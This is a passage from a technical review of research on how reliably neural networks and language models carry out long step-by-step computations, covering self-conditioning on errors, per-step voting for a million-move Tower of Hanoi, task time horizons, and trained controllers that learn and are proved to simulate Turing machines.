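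Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it already contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, which amounts to teacher forcing, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in small and large models alike, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a text full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more probable.

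Self-conditioning makes a failed run worse, but it cannot shorten the horizon as defined here, because the horizon depends only on the first mistake and the history contains no errors until then. The error rate after a correct history determines the horizon, and in the largest models that rate hardly rose over 100 turns. Self-conditioning does matter for tasks that allow corrections, because it makes recovery from a mistake less likely.

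Chains of thought removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to use them. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Alternatively, the models may have handled each turn independently because the setup deleted the chains of thought from earlier turns. Consistent with the second explanation, deleting the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models without a chain of thought. Asking a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

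In the last experiment, the model received all the words at once. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models failed with more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed with four, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model based on it, handled more than 100. The table shows how many steps other reasoning models completed with at least 80% accuracy, and the constant error rate per step that would produce this result.

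| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Adding numbers is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add them in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues note that a task whose steps depend strictly on each other would be a better test for future models. All the reasoning models in these experiments and in the two Hanoi studies are from the 2025 generation. The lengths at which they failed don't indicate what later models can do, and even within that generation the lengths differed by a factor of 18.

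### A million moves without an error

A longer chain of thought can reduce errors, and so can correcting them after every step. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took the second approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) and completed a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a language model for one move at a time. Every request contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model never had to search a long text for a disk.

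For each move, the system collected answers from repeated requests until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all wrong votes agree. Any series of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong exchanged, that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The mirror image contains $k$ more wrong votes than right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. Hence

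$$P(\text{right move}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the chance of getting all $n$ moves right is this number raised to the power $n$. The table shows the result for $p=0.99$ and 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead $k$ | Votes per move, on average | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance that all moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
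| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the lead has to grow only logarithmically with the number of moves. With a lead of 4, the whole puzzle takes about 4.3 million votes.

This works because the system votes before an error can affect the next move, much as rounding a stored carry after every column stops it from drifting. Voting on finished answers is much less effective, and Sinha and colleagues found that it only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete. If almost every run contains a mistake, the right final answer is too rare to win the vote.

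The method depends on three conditions. The task has to divide into small steps that a model can do from a short description of the current state. Someone has to give the model the strategy. And the errors have to be independent enough for correct votes to outnumber them. If the model's most likely move were wrong in one position out of 100,000, a run would include about ten such positions, and more votes would only make the wrong move more likely to win. Long carries caused the same problem when researchers averaged several Neural GPUs.

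The Tower of Hanoi result shows that an error rate above zero need not put a fixed limit on the length of a task. It does not show that the model had learned to solve long puzzles by itself, because an outside program tracked the disks, counted the votes and ran the loop. Back de Luca and colleagues' exact addition system divides the work in the same way.

### Whether real work has a constant failure rate

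Programming projects involve many kinds of steps, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, which repeats one. To measure how well models do such work, the research organisation METR defines a task's length as the time skilled people need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2025 essay *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* proposes a simple explanation for METR's early data. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task requires, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay.

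This hypothesis makes a prediction that anyone can check. The formula for $H_s$ gives

$$\frac{H_{0.5}}{H_{0.8}} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1,$$

whatever the failure rate is. In 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. The ratio is therefore at least 5.3. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the exact ratio is unknown, but the figures do not fit a single constant rate.

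Differences in difficulty could explain this even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose that on half of all tasks the model works for an average of 6 hours before a fatal error, and on the other half for an average of 200 hours. The overall success rate after $t$ hours is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t/6}+\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t/200}.$$

The success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 2.9 hours and to 50% for tasks of about 15.6 hours, a ratio of 5.3. Most of the short tasks that fail are hard ones. Among long tasks, almost all the hard ones fail, and the success rate then declines slowly because only the easy ones are left.

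The same effect would appear if the failure rate fell during each task, for example because most mistakes that cause failure occur while the model is working out what to do. Two points on a curve are not enough to tell these explanations apart. METR also estimates both horizons from a smooth curve fitted to results on tasks of many lengths, so the ratio depends partly on the shape of that curve.

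On a single repetitive task, the deviation from a constant error rate should go the other way, with accuracy falling more abruptly. In the worked example of Raju and Netrapalli's law, accuracy is 80% at length 79 and 50% at length 120, which is only 1.5 times as long. A model can therefore fail abruptly on one kind of puzzle and gradually on a varied set of tasks, and neither pattern would imply a constant error rate.

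There is also evidence that the causes of failure change as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 records of AI agents based on GPT-5 variants and Claude models. The agents used websites, operating systems and databases, or controlled simulated robots. The researchers lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 40 records.

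As tasks became longer, the dominant failures became errors of planning, such as doing steps in the wrong order, and errors of memory, such as forgetting a restriction in the original instructions. The chance that an agent forgets a restriction probably depends on how long ago it read the instructions, unlike the chance of a random slip in one step. But a change in the mix of failures doesn't by itself show that the total failure rate changes. Wang and colleagues' longer tasks also contained more subgoals and conditions, so length and difficulty increased together.

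*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks when better software manages its memory, tools and retries. A failure rate estimated from such tasks therefore describes the whole system, not just the trained weights. The survey leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliable these systems will be on longer tasks.

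## Training a network to run any program

One machine can add, sort and solve the Tower of Hanoi if it has the right program for each task. A network that had learned to work as such a machine would be the strongest evidence that gradient descent can find algorithms, because a single set of weights would give correct answers for every task and input length.

### Turing machines

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table lists what to write, where to move and which state comes next. The rules below add 1 to a binary number, starting at its rightmost digit, and need only one working state.

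| Symbol under the head | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | move left and repeat |
| 0 | 1 | stop |
| blank | 1 | stop |

Given 1011, the machine changes the two rightmost 1s to 0s and the next 0 to a 1, which gives 1100. The tape holds everything that grows with the input, so the same three rules work for numbers of any length.

Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm. Alan Turing showed that one *universal* machine can do the work of all the others. It reads another machine's table of rules and input from its tape and follows that table step by step, while its own table never changes. A network that learned the universal machine's finite table could therefore run any program, as long as it could also find the right cell on the tape and keep track of its state for millions of steps.

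### A tape in the scratchpad

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, trained transformers to keep the tape in their scratchpad. Every line of the scratchpad is a copy of the previous line with a few small changes. For 4324+139, the model writes these lines:

| Numbers | Carry | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 432e + 13j | 1 | 3 |
| 43c + 1d | 0 | 63 |
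| 4d + b | 0 | 463 |
| e + ^ | 0 | 4463 |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column that the model is adding, much as a head marks a cell. In the second line, c and d stand for 2 and 3, which add up to 6 with the carry from the first line. The sign ^ marks a number that has run out of digits.

The model mostly copies text, so Hou and colleagues chose a positional encoding suited to copying. In the addition model, six of the 16 attention heads in each layer can attend only to the last few tokens. The other heads can attend to the whole text but receive no information about position. Together, the heads can find an earlier place where the same few tokens occurred and copy whatever came next, like an induction head that matches several tokens instead of one.

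| Task | Longest training problems | Test problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Gradient descent on a small regression problem | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

A 100-digit sum takes roughly 15,000 tokens in this format. If errors are independent and equally likely at every token, 98% accuracy means about one error in 750,000 tokens. But accuracy on longer sums varied considerably between five runs with different starting weights.

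Hou and colleagues also trained transformers on ten randomly generated Turing machines, each with five states and 15 symbols. The transformers were almost always right on tapes two to three times as long as the training tapes. But each test covered only one step of the machine, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors might accumulate over many steps. Each transformer also learned only one machine's table, whereas a universal machine has to follow any table it reads.

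Their theoretical result has a similar gap. They prove that a RASP program with a line count proportional to $n$ can simulate a Turing machine for a number of steps exponential in $n$. The proof requires that the head stay within the input and that no sequence of $n$ symbols occur twice in the input or in what the machine generates. Long random strings usually meet the second condition if $n$ is large enough. A row of a hundred nines violates it, because every group of $n$ nines is identical and cannot be used to identify the program's position in the row.

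### What a fixed alphabet prevents

Repeated symbols cause trouble for a more general reason. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which problems a transformer with a chain of thought can learn in a way that extends to longer inputs. Their answer involves $\mathrm{TC}^0$, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of simple logic and majority gates in which the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows at most polynomially.

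A transformer that answers immediately can express only problems in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. With a chain of thought it can simulate any Turing machine, which is how theorists have often explained the benefits of chains of thought. Kraus and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears if the procedure must also meet the known conditions for length generalisation. If a C-RASP program with the permitted positional information can produce both the chain of thought and the answer, then the problem is already in $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

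The result assumes a fixed, finite alphabet and standard positional encodings. It also relies on the idealised learner from the theorem about limit transformers, so it does not describe what SGD does. It implies that for a problem outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, this learner must fail at some schedule of longer test lengths, however long its training inputs become. Most researchers believe that evaluating bracketed logical formulas and tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements are both outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it.

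### What extra symbols restore

A transformer that simulates a tape has to search its earlier text for a given cell, and then for the latest value written there. Kraus and colleagues change the format of the text so that neither search is necessary.

Each cell first gets its own symbol, called a *signpost*, so that the model can find the cell by name instead of by position. Signposts are a more general form of index hints. A longer tape requires more signposts, so the alphabet is no longer fixed. In training, the signposts start at a random point in a long list, as the labels in index hints do.

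Signposts alone do not identify the latest value, because a cell's name appears in the text every time the machine changes it. Flip-flop models often made mistakes in this situation. Kraus and colleagues therefore record each change as a pair of old and new values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the text records the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There are two changes into 1 and one out of it, so the cell must now contain 1. The order of the changes no longer matters, so the model only has to count them, which it can do by spreading its attention evenly over them.

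With both additions, Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. The chain of thought grows only in proportion to the number of steps plus the length of the input, whereas a Turing Program copies the whole tape at every step. But the counts that the model compares differ by at most 1, so after 1,000 changes to one cell it has to detect a difference of about 0.1% in the shares of attention. The required precision therefore still grows with the length of the computation.

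Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. For parity, the model alternately wrote "even" and "odd" until it had written one more word than the string had ones, and the last word was the answer. This format worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. For tracking five objects, signposts extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the results further. These figures come from the three best runs for each format, which the researchers selected partly by their accuracy on longer problems.

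### Neural Programmer-Interpreters

In all these experiments, the transformer has to find the right part of the tape in its own text. A different design stores the tape outside the network, and a small network called the *controller* moves a head over it. The controller reads the current cell directly, and the symbols it writes stay exactly as written.

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015, is an LSTM controller of this kind that can also call subprograms by name. To do addition, for example, it calls ADD1 to add one column and LSHIFT to move the head one column to the left. It trains on *traces*, which are complete records of correct computations, including every call.

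In the original traces, the program ADD repeated these two calls until it ran out of digits. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, rewrote the traces so that ADD handles one column and then calls itself to do the rest. Because every call resets the LSTM's state to zero, the network now starts each column with no memory of the earlier ones, apart from the carry written on the scratchpad. In the error recursion, $L$ is therefore 0 from one column to the next.

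For bubble sort, Cai and colleagues trained the network on lists of two numbers. Without recursion, it sorted 6.7% of lists of three numbers and none of the lists of eight. With recursion, it sorted every test list, up to 90 numbers long. For quicksort, they used only four training traces, each from a list of five numbers. The version without recursion sorted 73% of lists of 11 numbers and 3% of lists of 25, while the recursive version made no mistakes on lists of up to 70.

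After training on 200 addition traces with numbers of at most three digits, both versions passed every test up to 5,000 digits. But Cai and colleagues could prove only the recursive version correct. A single call can involve only a limited number of observations, so they listed every sequence that can occur in one. They then ran the trained network on problems that cover all these sequences and checked each output. Longer sums only repeat the same kinds of call, so the network must be right on every sum.

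The proof applies to the trained network itself, so it shows that gradient descent can produce a network that adds numbers of any length exactly, provided that the tape is outside the network and the network's state returns to zero after every column. But the training traces show how to divide the problem into subprograms and where each call begins and ends, so the network has to learn little of the algorithm on its own.

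### Learning from visible actions

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, remove these annotations. They place a controller on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step the controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and either moves one cell in any of four directions or stops. A hand-designed expert controller solves each problem on the same grid. The trace records what the expert reads and writes and where it moves, but not its internal states. The researchers compare this to students watching a teacher work at a blackboard without knowing the teacher's thoughts.

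Traces of this kind avoid the obstacle in Gold's theorem. Papazov and Flammarion proved in an earlier paper that such traces are enough to identify any computable procedure in the limit. They also proved that no method can learn every grid controller from a reasonable number of traces of reasonable length, so success on a few tasks does not guarantee success on others.

The main learned controller is simpler than an LSTM. Its state $h$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Every symbol $x$ has three tables of weights, $A_x$, $B_x$ and $C_x$. When the controller reads $x$, it multiplies its current state by each of them:

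$$\text{new state} = A_x h, \qquad \text{writing scores} = B_x h, \qquad \text{moving scores} = C_x h.$$

The controller writes the symbol with the highest writing score and makes the move with the highest moving score. If $h$ has a single 1 that marks the current state, and every column of the tables has a single 1, the controller works exactly like the table of a Turing machine. Ideal weights therefore exist. During training, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the scores predict the expert's next action.

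Small errors can build up in this design because nothing rounds $h$ between steps. But only the state can drift, since the grid contains only definite symbols. Some drift is also harmless. If all the numbers in $h$ shrink or grow by the same factor, the highest score is still the highest.

### Millions of correct actions in a row

The table shows the controllers that Papazov and colleagues selected for each arithmetic task. None of these controllers made a mistake at the longest length tested.

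| Task | Training traces | Longest training numbers | Weights | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |

At each length, Papazov and colleagues tested ten random problems and every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777…7 and 222…2. They included the repeated-digit pairs because random tests had missed failures in the Neural GPU. The expert adds the digits of the second number to the first number one at a time. When both numbers consist of 5,000 nines, the first of these additions sends a carry through 4,999 digits.

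That sum takes 50,070,010 steps, and a single wrong action counts as failure. With an error rate of one in a million per step, the chance of completing the sum without an error would be about $e^{-50}$, or 1 in $5\times10^{21}$. Multiplying two numbers of 1,000 nines takes 15,012,991 steps. If small errors in these weights do add up, they did not change any action in runs thousands of times longer than any training trace.

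For the universal task, the expert has 15 states and reads the table of a Turing machine from the grid. It uses three movable bookmarks to jump between the table and the simulated tape. Papazov and colleagues trained a controller with 4,335 weights on 75 traces of five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols, and then tested it on inputs of 500 symbols. The tests included five programs absent from training, such as reversing and copying a string, and one simulated machine with about 2,000 states. The controller passed every test with the same weights, and the longest test took 15,316,822 steps.

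All these tests used teacher forcing, but a controller passed only if it chose the expert's action at every step. Such a controller would also complete the run perfectly on its own, because each matching action leaves the grid in the same state and leads the controller to read the same next symbol. However, the main controllers computed many steps in parallel during the tests, and computing them one at a time can round numbers differently, which could change an action.

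Papazov and colleagues tried nine training schedules for each arithmetic task, and many runs did not reach the longest length. Five reached it for binary addition, five for decimal addition, three for binary multiplication and two for decimal multiplication. On binary addition, all nine controllers passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits. The exact learning that György and colleagues call for would rule out such failures.

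Papazov and colleagues also tested a version in which a softmax turns every column of weights into probabilities. It learned binary arithmetic and the universal task in some configurations, but on decimal arithmetic it could not fit even small training sets. The success does not depend on one particular design, since ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs also reached the longest lengths on both binary tasks, in one selected run each.

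### Wrong controllers that fit every short trace

Training on short numbers could have produced a controller that fails on longer ones. Papazov and colleagues proved this by building a wrong controller for binary addition. It follows the expert, except that it counts the digits of the first number and stops if it finds a fourth. On 1111+1, it stops after four actions without solving the sum.

The 14 strings of one to three binary digits make 196 possible sums. The wrong controller's trace is identical to the expert's on all of them, so even a complete set of short traces would not rule it out. One trace with a four-digit first number would rule it out, but a version with one more state could then stop at the fifth digit. A similar controller for multiplication agrees with the expert when the first number has at most five digits.

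Gradient descent mostly avoided these solutions. Papazov and colleagues studied softmax controllers whose state contains two or three times as many numbers as the expert has states, more than enough to represent the wrong rules. Five of the six training configurations for addition reached the longest test length, as did five of the six for multiplication.

A bias toward simple rules would explain this, since the wrong controllers need 14 and 38 states and the experts only 11 and 32. The starting weights may also help. At first the controllers mostly keep their state regardless of the input, and starting to count digits would not lower the training loss. Papazov and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. They warn that gradient descent may not always select the simplest controller, and that the number of states may be the wrong measure of simplicity. They also do not know whether the failed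 runs learned rules similar to the wrong ones they constructed.

### Why longer tests cannot settle the matter

A controller that is correct on 5,000-digit inputs could in principle fail on 5,001-digit inputs. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two grid controllers and calculate a test length such that, if the two agree at that length, they will also agree on all longer inputs.

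No algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers, a test length sufficient to establish whether they agree on all inputs. Given any Turing machine and an input for it, we can build two controllers that each simulate the machine for as many steps as their own input has symbols. Both take the same visible actions during the simulation. They end with different actions if the machine stops within that time, and with the same action otherwise, so they agree on every input only if the machine never stops. An algorithm that calculated a sufficient test length would therefore let us determine whether any given machine ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

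For each pair of controllers, some finite length is enough, but no general method can find it, just as no algorithm can calculate the training length that two-layer C-RASP programs need. A proof of correctness has to use the structure of the particular controller.

### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

A trained controller that runs in 32-bit arithmetic is a finite-state machine, but it has far too many states to examine, so Papazov and colleagues extract a smaller machine from it. They run the controller on many inputs and record its state $h$ at every step. They then group recorded states that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and each group becomes one state of the smaller machine. If reading a symbol can lead from one group to two different groups, they merge those two. If two members of a group produce different actions, they halve $\varepsilon$ and start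 again.

For the softmax version they use another method. They continue training with a penalty on every column of probabilities $p$,

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2,$$

which is zero only when one probability is 1 and the others are 0. Over 5,000 updates, the weight of the penalty rises from 0.00001 to 100,000. The researchers then replace the largest entry in each column with 1 and all the others with 0.

The extracted machines differ from the experts. The first method gave 22 states for binary addition, where the expert has 11, and 44 for the universal task, where the expert has 15. Gradient descent had produced a different way of organising the computation, just as it had when a small transformer learned majority without the equal attention that theorists expected.

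To prove that such a machine behaves exactly like the expert, Papazov and colleagues divide the expert's work into phases, such as looking for the plus sign or passing on a carry. They match each phase with one or more states of the extracted machine. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, they check that both machines write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching phases. Binary addition requires 50 checks and decimal multiplication 1,509. If all the checks succeed and the phases cover everything that can happen, the machines agree at every step of every computation, however long.

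These eight proofs cover all four arithmetic tasks and the universal one. According to the proofs for the universal task, the extracted machines correctly simulate every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked the arguments themselves. They also published programs that carry out the finite checks. No program has verified the argument that the phases cover every input, so confidence in it depends on human readers.

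### From the extracted machine to the network

The proofs concern the extracted machines, and a separate argument has to connect them to the trained weights. For the softmax version, the connection is a condition on the margin. Let $\mu$ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any rival when the network's state is exactly right. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the *leakage*, the largest total difference between the network's actual state and the exact one at any step of any run. Let $\rho$ be the largest rounding error in a single score. The network always chooses the same actions as the extracted machine if

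$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho.$$

The table entries lie between 0 and 1, so an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the state can reduce the lead by at most $\varepsilon$. Rounding can lower the correct score by $\rho$ and raise a competing score by $\rho$, which accounts for the other term. If every correct entry is above 0.99 and every other entry is below 0.01, then $\mu$ is more than 0.98, and the network can tolerate a lot of leakage.

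The difficulty is that $\varepsilon$ has to cover runs of every length. In the arithmetic controllers trained with the penalty, the largest entry of each column is above $1-0.00000012$. The other entries add up to the amount by which the largest falls short of 1, and both count as error, so one step can add at most 0.00000024 to the leakage. Columns of probabilities do not amplify old errors, so this is the case $L=1$ of the earlier recursion. Ignoring rounding, the worst-case bound stays below the margin for about four million steps, less than a tenth of the number in the longest addition test.

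Leakage can also disappear. When a wrong state and the right one lead to the same next state, the probability that had leaked into the wrong state returns to the right one. A proof for all lengths would have to show that this happens often enough, but Papazov and colleagues assume it. Rounding could also remove leakage, because 32-bit arithmetic can turn a small enough probability into exactly 0. Longer training with a larger penalty brought the leaked probabilities down to the smallest positive numbers the format can represent, but not to 0.

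The other extraction method relies on the assumption that further runs of the network would not change the extracted machine. In the experiments, the machine for binary addition stopped changing after four runs, and the one for decimal multiplication after 1,870. This is good evidence, but a rare input could still lead the network to a state that none of these runs reached. The extracted machines are therefore exact if the proofs hold, but whether the trained networks are exact depends on assumptions that tests can support but not prove. The proof by Cai and colleagues does not require such an assumption about long runs, because their network's state returns to zero at every call.

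### What each method adds to plain training

A network trained only on questions and answers has to discover the intermediate steps and a way to store them. Each of these methods supplies some of this in advance.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What has a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Programs | the full tape after every step, and an encoding suited to copying | suitable programs exist |
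| Signposts and recorded changes | a name for every cell, and a record of every change | an idealised learner succeeds |
| Recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter | an outside tape, and traces with every call marked | the trained network |
| Grid controllers | an outside grid, and traces of visible actions | the extracted machine |

In every case, someone had to know an algorithm for the task before training began. The grid controllers receive less help than the other kind with an outside memory, because they have to infer the expert's states. But their traces still break each problem into steps so small that every action depends on one symbol and a limited memory.

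Back de Luca and colleagues give their very wide networks even more help, using training examples that explicitly state every local rule, but their proof covers training itself. Papazov and colleagues point out that this method requires new training whenever the available memory grows. Back de Luca and colleagues tested real networks on permutations but not on arithmetic, which would require too many networks.

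In a method called LLM-PV, a language model proposes the text of a program and a separate check determines whether to accept it, so no new network has to be trained. Program text has no weights that could be slightly wrong, and an ordinary computer can run it on inputs of any length. The method replaces the expert's traces with the language model's existing knowledge of programming, so its results are weak evidence about whether gradient descent could have found the same procedure from examples of the task. The method also depends on the quality of the check. A test on all 196 short binary sums would accept a program that stops at the fourth digit, just as it would accept the wrong controller with 14 states.
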